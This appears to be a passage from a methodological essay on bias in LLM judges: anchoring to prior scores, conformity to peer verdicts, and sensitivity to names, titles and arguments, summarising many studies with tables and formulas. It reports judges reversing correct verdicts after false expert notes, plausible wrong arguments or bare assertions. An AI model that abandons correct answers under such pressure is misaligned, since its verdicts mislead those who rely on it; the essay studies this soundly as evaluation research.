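The intervals treat the 20 answers, rather than the repeated calls, as the sample. Seven of the eight exclude zero, though two barely do. Among the three Llama models, the smallest model's scores moved the most and the middle one's the least, so size doesn't predict the effect. The type of task mattered more, with scores for code reviews falling by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types.

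A small change in scores can have a large effect on decisions. Gemma's average score fell by less than a third as much as Llama 3.2 3B's, yet its acceptance rate fell by nearly twice as much. Acceptance changes only when a score crosses the pass mark of 4, so the size of the drop depends on how many scores started just above it. A team that acts on accept-or-reject verdicts should measure those verdicts directly.

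It is less clear how much of the drop is anchoring, because the third prompt also added an attempt number and never showed a passing score. A judge that becomes stricter whenever it sees a prior score would produce the same drop as a judge that moves toward the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest a matched prompt with an irrelevant number. One way to do this is to keep the layout fixed and change a single line:

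| Line in the prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "Prior score: not recorded" | The mention of an earlier evaluation |
| "Ticket number: 2.7" | A number that isn't a score |
| "Prior score: 2.7" | A failing score |
| "Prior score: 4.7" | A passing score |

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. When the researchers added a reference answer labeled with a score of 5, five judges changed 35% to 49% of their scores. But the reference answer also gives judges useful information about what a good answer looks like. Simply listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 46% of scores. The share of changed scores is therefore weak evidence of anchoring unless the experimenter also checks whether the scores moved toward the number shown.

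### Whether the size of the number matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a prior score of 1 has more effect than one of 3.9, using GPT-4.1 and one creative-writing answer. The model's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to "4" as the first digit of its score rose from 7% to almost 100% when a prior score was present, whether that score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9.

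They call this response "threshold-like" because adding a prior score had a large effect while changing its value had almost none. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed little change of any kind.

But the evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks. An average of 4.36 means that GPT-4.1 was giving scores with decimals, so a lower prior score could have pulled its score from 4.5 to 4.2 without changing the first digit.

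GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summarization answer, where it showed ordinary anchoring. It gave the answer 4.25 with no history and an average of 3.82 when shown a prior score, and its score rose by 0.27 for each point of the prior score. A straight line with that slope gives about 3.4 when the prior score is 1 and about 4.2 when it is 3.9, and 4.2 is close to the score GPT-4.1 gave with no history. Since the same judge can show either pattern, an experiment needs several values of the prior score and many items.

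### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the same summarization answer. They told GPT-4.1 either to analyze each criterion separately before scoring or to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Added instruction | Score with no history | Score with a prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
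| Analyze step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard the history | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither the warning nor the instruction to analyze step by step reduced the total effect, and step-by-step analysis increased it by about half. With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer affected the scores GPT-4.1 gave, but they were still lower whenever a prior score was present.

The middle column shows that the warning raised the score even when there was no prior score to disregard. Without that column, the warning would have looked like a success, because the warned score of 4.04 is only 0.2 below the original 4.25, about half the original drop. Each remedy therefore needs its own control without a prior score.

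That result came from only one judge and one answer, and the warning worked better on data from a company's compliance system. The system sorted messaging campaigns into three classes, and people had checked the correct class for 441 of them. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had misclassified 222 of these. GPT-4.1 reclassified those 222 correctly 21.6% of the time with no history, 23.0% with a revision note, and 11.3% when the prompt also included the old wrong label.

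GPT-4.1 gave another model's wrong label 82% of the time when it saw that label and 66% of the time when it didn't. The two models share many mistakes, so only the 16-point difference is evidence of influence.

The older model had classified the other 219 campaigns correctly. For these, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with one, and its agreement with the wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. Of the 167 campaigns it had classified correctly without a label, it switched 17 to the wrong label it was shown. Some of these 17 might have changed anyway, but random changes wouldn't be expected to raise overall agreement with the wrong label.

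With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label, though the 95% interval for the difference extends about 5 points either way. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, which is too close to the original 7.8-point drop to call an improvement. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either instruction in general. Leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt is a more dependable fix.

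### When it is reasonable to follow an earlier score

The judges in these experiments didn't know that the prior scores were random. A judge that is unsure of its own score has good reason to give some weight to what looks like someone else's. If the two scores have independent errors, the most accurate average gives the earlier score this weight:

weight on the earlier score = B's error variance / (B's error variance + the earlier judge's error variance)

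Suppose B would score a reply 4 and the earlier judge scored it 2. If both judges are equally accurate, the weight on the earlier score is one half and the best estimate is 3. If the earlier judge's typical error is twice as large as B's, its variance is four times as large, so the weight is one fifth and the best estimate is 3.6.

GPT-4.1's score for the summarization answer moved by 0.27 points for each point of difference in the earlier score, which would be sensible if the earlier judge's typical error were about 1.7 times its own. But the prompt described the answer as a revision, so the earlier score presumably belonged to a different draft and deserved less weight. A threshold response is harder to defend, because a prior score of 3.9 is close to what GPT-4.1 would have given many of these answers anyway and should have much less effect than a prior score of 1.

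*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) shows that following a visible score can help when the score is right. Human specialists had graded 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. When models saw the specialists' rounded average, they scored the papers more accurately in all seven combinations of model and prompt. Llama 3.1 405B matched the specialists on 84% of papers, up from 64%.

Preiss and Yang also showed the models every score from 1 to 4 on each paper, and the models gave exactly the score shown in 32% of cases. A model that ignored the visible score would match it 25% of the time, because one of the four scores shown would always match its own. Copying therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 32%.

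An experimenter can test whether B treats the number as evidence by changing the description of its source. In one condition, the experimenter tells B that a computer drew the number at random, so a judge that weighs evidence should ignore it. In two others, the experimenter tells B that the earlier judge was right on either 90% or 55% of past replies, and a judge that uses evidence well should move more in the 90% condition. If B moves equally far in all three conditions, it is anchoring rather than using the information reasonably.

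### Adding a name to the verdict

To test the effect of a name, the experimenter keeps the verdict fixed and changes who supposedly gave it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, did this with judges that could check the work by running code, querying databases and opening files. A note in the prompt claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. Depending on the judge and dataset, judges shown this false note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without it.

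Some of those changes may be noise. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which reduces noise but doesn't remove it. If a judge passes a piece of work 70% of the time, the majority of three new runs will be a fail about 22% of the time, even without a note. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) handle this by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that change on repetition. They also include a neutral note, which describes an answer's author as a software engineer, to measure the effect of adding any note at all.

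Brown and colleagues varied the source in a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge read a note claiming that a failed piece of work contained particular errors, then marked which types of error it found. The note cited an expert, a reviewer, an automated checker, an earlier AI judge or nobody. All of these notes led the judge to mark more errors. Citing an expert had the largest effect, and citing an earlier AI judge had the smallest. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

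The ranking is mildly reassuring for a panel of AI judges, since A's messages would carry the label with the least influence. It also means that "Judge A's verdict: accept" could affect B less than "Prior verdict: accept". The conformity estimate subtracts the effect of the bare verdict, so it would then be negative even though B still moved toward A.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing two names with each other isn't enough. Ten judges rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale, with each set labeled as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". On average, the judges rated identical sets 0.43 points higher when the sets were labeled as the judge's own.

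Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed nearly the same apparent bias toward work labeled as their own, about 0.3 points. Compared with their ratings of unlabeled sets, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to work labeled as another model's. These labels name the author of the answer rather than a fellow judge, but a panel experiment also needs a condition without names. If B follows "Judge A" more than "Judge C", researchers need that condition to tell whether A's name adds influence or C's name removes it.

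Asking B whether the name mattered is a poor substitute for these comparisons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges most preferred answers labeled as written by an expert, followed by those attributed to a human, a language model, and an unknown source, but their explanations rarely mentioned such labels.

### Showing or hiding a discussion

A judge of a multi-agent system may see a whole discussion instead of one prior verdict. Guerra and colleagues had a model answer a question, read statements from six named people and answer again. Judges then rated the final answer from 1 to 5, once without the statements ("blind") and once with them ("informed").

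The six people were all correct, all wrong on the same point, or evenly split. Four small open models served as judges on questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science). GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini judged only the TruthfulQA questions.

Judges use a five-point scale differently even when they see the same thing. In the blind ratings, agreement among the four open models was only 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guerra and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates each judge's habits from its response to the discussion. For answer i and judge j, it calculates:

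μ = αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ) + γⱼdᵢ

θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The equation's last term applies only to informed ratings. The value of d is +1 when all the peers are correct, 0 when they are split and −1 when they are all wrong. A set of cutoffs turns μ into probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5, and a higher μ makes higher ratings more likely.

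The peer term γ measures the judge's response to the discussion. If γ is positive, the judge rates answers higher when the peers are correct and lower when they are wrong. A negative γ means the reverse.

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
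| GPT-4o | −0.10 | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | | |

If Mistral would rate an answer 4 or 5 half the time when blind, then with γ = 0.64 it would do so 65% of the time when the peers are all correct and 35% when they are all wrong. For Gemma on the same questions, the figures are 42% and 58%. Averaging judges that move in opposite directions could make a panel look unaffected even when most of its members are affected. Removing ratings of answers from each judge's own model family didn't change the direction of any open model's effect.

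To measure deference to the peers, the experimenter should replace d with a variable that is +1 when the answer agrees with them and −1 when it disagrees. Without a variable for agreement, the model can miss deference entirely. Suppose a judge adds half a point to every answer that agrees with the peers and subtracts half a point from every answer that doesn't. If half of the answers agree with the peers in each condition, the changes cancel and γ is about zero, even though the discussion changed every rating. The sign of γ is also not enough to show whether a judge defers to the peers or distrusts them. For example, γ may be negative because a correct answer looks better next to six wrong ones.

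The model also has no term for a judge that becomes stricter or more lenient whenever a discussion is visible, whatever the peers say. In the model, an evenly split discussion has no effect. Such a shift may explain part of the drop in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, and γ would not capture it. Adding a constant to μ for every informed rating would.

### Repetition, names and titles

Guerra and colleagues also estimated how repetition, names and titles each affected the final answers. Showing the model a claim six times instead of once changed the average rating of its final answer by at most 0.02 points. Names lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.15 points, and a title such as "team leader" lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.04.

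These figures measure the influence of names on the models that revised their answers. They don't measure any influence on the judges, who rated all of these answers blind. To test for that, the experimenter would have to show a judge the same discussion with and without the names.

The effect of titles was small on average but large in one condition. On TruthfulQA, when all six people were wrong, the average estimated probability that the final answer supported their claim was 26% without a title and 40% with one. When the people were correct or evenly split, the title made little difference. An experiment on judges should report the effect of a title separately for right and wrong verdicts.

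### Checking the judges against known answers

Judging whether a change in rating is an improvement or a mistake requires knowing how good the answer was. So Guerra and colleagues had the four open models rate a known correct answer and a known wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
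| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

These judges were often unsure when they didn't have the correct answer, so agreement among six people could reasonably have affected their ratings. Guerra and colleagues defined high and low quality in their model using the ratings in the right-hand column, which were made with the correct answer available. The judges rated the experimental answers without it, so the quality scale comes from an easier task than the one they were doing.

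The experiment never combined the peer discussion with known answers, so it can't show whether the discussion made the judges better or worse at telling right from wrong. The shop could find out by having B rate 100 replies that staff know are good and 100 they know are bad, with and without A's verdicts. If B's average ratings for the two groups differ by 1.6 points without A's verdicts and 2.0 points with them, the verdicts are helping. If the averages differ by only 1.2 points with the verdicts, B would do better without them.

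## Testing whether reasons did the persuading

Suppose judge A writes, "Accept. The customer says the seal is intact," and judge B changes its verdict on the earphones reply from rejection to acceptance. The sentence about the seal may have persuaded B. But B may also have followed A's name or the bare word "accept", or trusted the message because it was longer. Even a random score with no reasons attached can move a judge, so an experimenter who wants to credit the reasons has to vary them. Four comparisons help:

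| Test | What the experimenter compares | What persuasion by reasons predicts | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A's verdict with and without its reason | B changes more often with the reason | A longer message may seem more credible whatever it says |
| Source | The same argument with and without A's name | Most of the change remains without the name | The wording can still suggest an expert |
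| Quality | A sound argument and an empty or faulty one | B changes less often for the weaker argument | A fluent false argument can persuade too |
| Accuracy | Arguments for correct verdicts and for wrong ones | B changes more often toward correct verdicts, if it can judge the arguments | B may already be less sure of the verdicts it got wrong |

The accuracy test measures whether persuasion is useful, which is a separate question from whether it happened.

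The quality test depends on what B can check. If B can't see the customer's messages, it can't tell a true claim about the seal from an invented one, so it may respond equally to both even if it reads the argument closely. A plainly irrelevant reason, such as one about the returns policy for shoes, is a fairer choice for the faulty version.

### The break-even ratio

Let a be the share of B's first verdicts that are correct. Let h be the share of those correct verdicts that B reverses (harmful revision), and b the share of its wrong verdicts that it reverses (beneficial revision). For accept-or-reject verdicts:

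change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Accuracy rises only if the first term is larger than the second, which means:

b/h > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It is 4 for a judge that starts out 80% accurate and 9 for one that starts out 90% accurate. Suppose B reads A's messages about 1,000 replies, then reverses 5% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, for a ratio of 6:

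| | B starts at 80% | B starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that become wrong | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| Wrong verdicts that become correct | 60 of 200 | 30 of 100 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.0 points | −1.5 points |

The same behavior helps the weaker judge and hurts the stronger one, which has more correct verdicts to lose and fewer mistakes to fix.

A judge can reach the break-even ratio without reading A's messages. Suppose B is 90% accurate on 1,000 replies and judges each one again from scratch. On average, as many verdicts will change from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct. If 18 of its 900 correct verdicts become wrong (2%), about 18 of its 100 wrong verdicts will become correct (18%), which is a ratio of 9. B's mistakes are mostly on replies it is unsure about, so it reverses them more readily whatever A says. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence that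 B can tell good arguments from bad ones.

When there are more than two possible verdicts, b should count only the wrong verdicts that become correct, because B can also swap one wrong verdict for another. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and then reconsider 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. Only 37% of the first answers to those questions were correct, so the break-even ratio was 0.58. When the copies reconsidered without seeing one another's answers, 24% of the correct answers became wrong and 22% of the wrong ones became correct, yet accuracy rose by 5 points.

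The value of *a* should come from the items on which B reads a message, where B's accuracy can be far below its overall accuracy. If A and B are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of replies, and B is right on only half of those. A panel that confers only when its judges disagree would have a break-even ratio of 1, rather than the 9 implied by B's overall accuracy.

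### When another assistant disagrees with every answer

Tang and Lin used the break-even formula to analyze their experiment on 1,989 yes-or-no questions (890 medical, 299 scientific and 800 legal). Five models answered each question, then reconsidered in the three conditions described earlier: a neutral request, anonymous disagreement and disagreement from a specialist. Neither dissenting assistant offered a reason. The table shows the results when the specialist disagreed. Tang and Lin tested the last four models in the table, which are newer, on only 250 questions and with somewhat different prompts.

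| Model | Initial accuracy | Correct answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Break-even ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
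| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

All five original models lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The expert label explains only part of this. By the formula, Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 4 points after the neutral request and about 16 after either kind of disagreement, so the label made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 1.4 points after anonymous disagreement but lost accuracy when the disagreement carried the expert label. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with the label than without it.

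Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to clear its break-even ratio, by one question. It corrected four answers and spoiled three. It reversed both correct and wrong answers at the same rates as it did after the neutral request. The simplest explanation is that it ignored the specialist, which protected its accuracy but doesn't show that it can recognize a good objection.

These losses don't predict how a working panel would perform, because the other assistant contradicted every answer, which a real second judge wouldn't do. It was therefore right only when the model was wrong, which for these models was 10% to 17% of the time. If GPT-4o-mini and another judge disagreed on questions where each was right half the time, and GPT-4o-mini reversed its answers at the rates in the table, its accuracy on those questions would rise by almost 6 points. The rates might well be different on such questions,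 but the experiment mainly measures how readily a model reverses its answers when contradicted, and the effect on accuracy depends on how often the other judge is right.

### The same argument with and without a label

Tang and Lin's comparison without padding tests the effect of the source, because the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave the same argument. The expert label raised reversals by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the four newer models, the increases ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of these four was significant on its own, but together they averaged 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

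Most of the reversals didn't depend on the label. The published rates imply that GPT-4o-mini reversed about 31% of its answers when the specialist gave the argument and 26% when the anonymous assistant did. That is consistent with persuasion by reasons, but the comparison had no condition that gave an answer without an argument, so it can't show how much the argument added.

A separate comparison added arguments to the specialist's bare answers, and reversals rose by 13 to 36 points in five models. In the four newest models, the change was between −3 and +4 points, with no clear effect in any of them. The prompts also varied in how much padding they contained, so these effect sizes are rough.

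In the unpadded test with the expert label, the arguments lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 19.7 points from an initial 91.8%. The model corrected 70.0% of its mistakes after reading an argument for the right answer, but it abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers after reading an argument for the wrong one. The first rate was 2.5 times the second, far below the 11.2 times needed to keep accuracy from falling.

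GPT-4o-mini saw arguments for the right answer only on questions it had first got wrong, where it was probably less sure of itself. The gap between 70.0% and 27.7% therefore does not establish that true arguments were more convincing. A better test would use questions on which the model gives each answer about half the time when it works alone. Its own leaning would then favor neither side, so if correct arguments still persuaded it more often, the difference would have to come from the arguments themselves.

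Tang and Lin also told models to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change. This instruction cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76 across three models when they were shown bare answers. It had less effect when models were shown arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 20% of its correct answers instead of 25%, and the four newer models showed no clear change.

Even a meaningless group label can affect whether a model adopts its peers' answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.4% when the model and its peers were all in "Group Blue", and 4.2% when the peers were in "Group Green". An argument from a judge in another group might therefore fail because of the label alone. For the source test, the experimenter should remove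 model names, vendors and roles from A's message, as well as the letter A.

### Peers that give no reasons

Qu and colleagues measured harmful and beneficial revision in four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, each model saw six simulated people give answers such as "I go with (B)" and then answered again. In the baseline condition, three of the six gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

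| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

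Peers who were unanimously wrong raised harmful revision by 47 points, while peers who were unanimously correct raised beneficial revision by only 19. Qu and colleagues caution that part of this gap may exist because the questions a model first got wrong were harder.

The baseline also skews the comparison. Mixed peers already give the correct answer three votes and no wrong answer more than one, so moving to six correct votes is a smaller change than moving to six identical wrong ones. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time in both directions, so its apparent asymmetry comes almost entirely from the baseline. For the other three models, harmful revision was also more common than beneficial revision when the peers were unanimous, so the baseline can't fully explain the asymmetry.

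The peers gave no reasons, so reasons can't explain any of these changes. Even when all six peers said they were unsure, the models changed 25% of their answers. To measure what reasons add, an experimenter should start with a single peer, because six unanimous peers already make a model like Qwen change almost as many answers as it can.

### Longer and shorter rebuttals

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, varied how much of an argument a model saw. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed, then presented one model's reasoning to the other as a user's rebuttal. The rebuttal contained the full reasoning, the reasoning with half its sentences missing, or only the answer. They also tried three casual messages, and a comparison in which the model saw both answers side by side and chose the one it judged more accurate. The table gives averages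 over eight models.

| What the model saw | Switched from a correct answer | Switched from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A casual remark about where the two arguments first diverged | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
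| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |

The first three rows pass the content test, because models switched more often when they saw more of the reasoning, even when it led to a wrong answer. Yet a five-word assertion with no reasoning persuaded models more often than any of them. The formal rebuttals also asked the model to assess the reasoning and consider its own earlier analysis, while the casual ones did not, so only comparisons between rows that share a template can isolate the effect of the reasons.

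Kim and Khashabi measured the benefit of each format as the second column minus the first. By that measure, full reasoning (21 points) does better than the answer alone (15 points). The measure suits their data, in which about half of the first answers were correct. With the same rates and a model that started at 90% accuracy, full reasoning would lower accuracy by 34 points and the answer alone by 12. The format that looks best in their data can therefore be among the worst for a model that is usually right.

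The side-by-side comparison did best on their measure, at 25 points. For a panel, this suggests giving B the two opposing arguments in a fresh request, without indicating which verdict was originally B's.

The quality of the reasoning also seemed to matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument when a model switched, and the original scored 2.6 points higher when it didn't. But correct rebuttals usually have better reasoning, and they also tend to occur when the first answer is wrong and the model is less sure. The scores alone can't show whether models switched because of the better reasoning or because they were already less sure. A model scoring other models' arguments may also share their bias toward fluent ones.

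### Empty and false arguments

In Hao and colleagues' quality test, one simulated peer always gave the same wrong answer but presented it in four ways. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates.

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
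|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The specific argument was more effective than the generic text for all three models, by 9, 25 and 18 points. This is good evidence that content mattered, although the specific arguments were also about 100 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one). The generic text had opposite effects on GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Without testing the generic text, an experimenter would credit the argument with GPT-4o's entire 22-point rise over the plain assertion, even though text containing no argument produced more than half of it.

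The copies of GPT-4o in the main experiment also read one another's real reasoning. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but adopted another copy's answer after reading the reasoning. Of these changes, 30% went from wrong to correct, 34% from correct to wrong, and 36% from one wrong answer to another. Some of the changes are probably noise, because identical requests to GPT-4o on another set of questions gave different answers 22% of the time. Hao and colleagues could estimate the noise by counting the opposite pattern, in which a copy kept its answer after reading the reasoning but changed it after seeing only the answers.

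A plausible argument can also make a judge more lenient without making it better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges could see the picture, and only the explanation given with the answer varied. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. With an ordinary explanation supporting the answer, those rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%.

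Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability from its standards. It measures ability as:

d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of bad answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has a d′ of 1.68, as does a judge that accepts 90% and 34%. The second judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones equally well but sets a lower bar for acceptance. Cai and colleagues found that, on average, explanations clearly lowered the bar, with no clear change in d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so reporting it alone would have hidden a drop of about 13 points in how often judges rejected wrong answers.

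The judges did respond to content. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 stricter. But explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, were no more effective on average than plain ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

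The explanations in this experiment always favored acceptance. For the earphone shop, the experimenter should also show B arguments for rejecting replies. If arguments for acceptance make B more lenient and arguments for rejection make it stricter, but d′ stays the same, then B is shifting toward whichever verdict the arguments favor and learning little from them.

### Corrupted rationales

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026), a verifier decided whether the evidence supported a proposed answer. For each of 400 questions, the evidence and answer stayed fixed while the rationale changed. The verifier saw either no rationale, the original, a paraphrase, or one of two corrupted versions. One swapped a key detail, such as a name or date, and the other argued for a different answer.

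Paraphrasing the rationale changed 1% to 4% of the support verdicts, depending on the dataset, while corrupting it changed 34% to 55%. Repeating the identical request changed 1.5%. The prompt had told the verifier to check the rationale. Without that instruction, paraphrasing changed at most 2.5% of verdicts and corrupting changed 10% to 22%. The verifier evidently responded more to the rationale's meaning than to its wording.

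Yet the verifier's verdict on the answer itself had often not changed. On one dataset, Zhang and Wu asked separately whether the evidence supported the answer and whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence. When a detail in the rationale was swapped, the verifier still called the answer supported 90% of the time but called the rationale faithful only 12% of the time. When the verifier gave a single verdict, a bad rationale could lead it to reject a good answer. An experimenter should therefore have B give one verdict on the chatbot's reply and another on A's argument.

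Sound rationales had little net effect. On the largest dataset, the verifier judged 86.5% of answers to be supported when given no rationale and 85.5% when given the original one. But 14% of the individual verdicts differed, and the changes in the two directions nearly canceled out. Corrupted rationales changed far fewer verdicts, only 2% to 8%, when the verifier was built on a DeepSeek reasoning model. Such a verifier resists bad arguments, but A's good arguments might not sway it either.

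### Criteria with no answer key

Many rubrics include criteria, such as friendliness or clarity, that have no correct verdict. The break-even formula doesn't apply to these criteria, but the content, source and quality tests still do, and the experimenter can also compare the judge with people who read the same arguments.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for plausibility in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. People and 17 models rated answers to everyday questions from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). They saw each answer alone, with an argument for it, with an argument against it, or with both. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, so the researchers analyzed OpenAI's models separately in case those models favored its writing. The table gives the average change in rating for questions about social situations.

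| Raters and answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, best answer | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| People, weaker answer | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI models, best answer | +0.26 | −1.70 | −0.60 |
| OpenAI models, weaker answer | +0.88 | −0.74 | +0.16 |
| Other models, best answer | +0.42 | −1.09 | −0.32 |
| Other models, weaker answer | +0.82 | −0.45 | +0.22 |

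Arguments against an answer lowered both people's and models' ratings. Arguments for the best answer raised the models' ratings but lowered people's. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for an obvious answer as a hint that the answer is in doubt. Arguments for the weaker answers raised the models' ratings nearly twice as much as people's. A model judge meant to reflect human taste would therefore give too much weight to supporting arguments. These results don't show whether the human ratings are right, since glib arguments can sway people too.

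Other evidence suggests that reasons matter less on questions of opinion. In *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), models changed their answers most often when peers gave reasons, but on opinion questions the reasons made a negligible difference. The two results may be compatible, because Cho and colleagues counted changes of answer, and a shift of half a point on a five-point scale often wouldn't change which answer a model picks. Ratings are more sensitive, so they better measure a criterion like friendliness.

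Researchers can also separate substance from style when the right verdict is in dispute. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models argue legal cases before other models acting as judges. In each of eight head-to-head trials, only one advocate received a summary of the arguments from the original case, and that advocate won more often. This suggests that legal content persuaded the judges to some extent, though the summary may also have made the advocate's writing more specific or more confident.

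### What blind human ratings add

Human ratings of the arguments can show whether B responds to good reasons or to any text that looks like a reason. The raters should not know who wrote an argument, what B decided, or whether B changed its verdict, since otherwise they may rate an argument as strong because it persuaded B.

Zhang and Wu used a blind rater to check 50 of their verifier's verdicts. The rater also judged the output unsupported in 19 of 20 cases where a corrupted rationale had led the verifier to withdraw its support. The rater rejected the output or found it unclear in 9 of 10 cases where the verifier had accepted a corrupted rationale. So the verifier's rejections were mostly sound, but many of its acceptances were not. Zhang and Wu deliberately included many difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate the verifier's overall accuracy.

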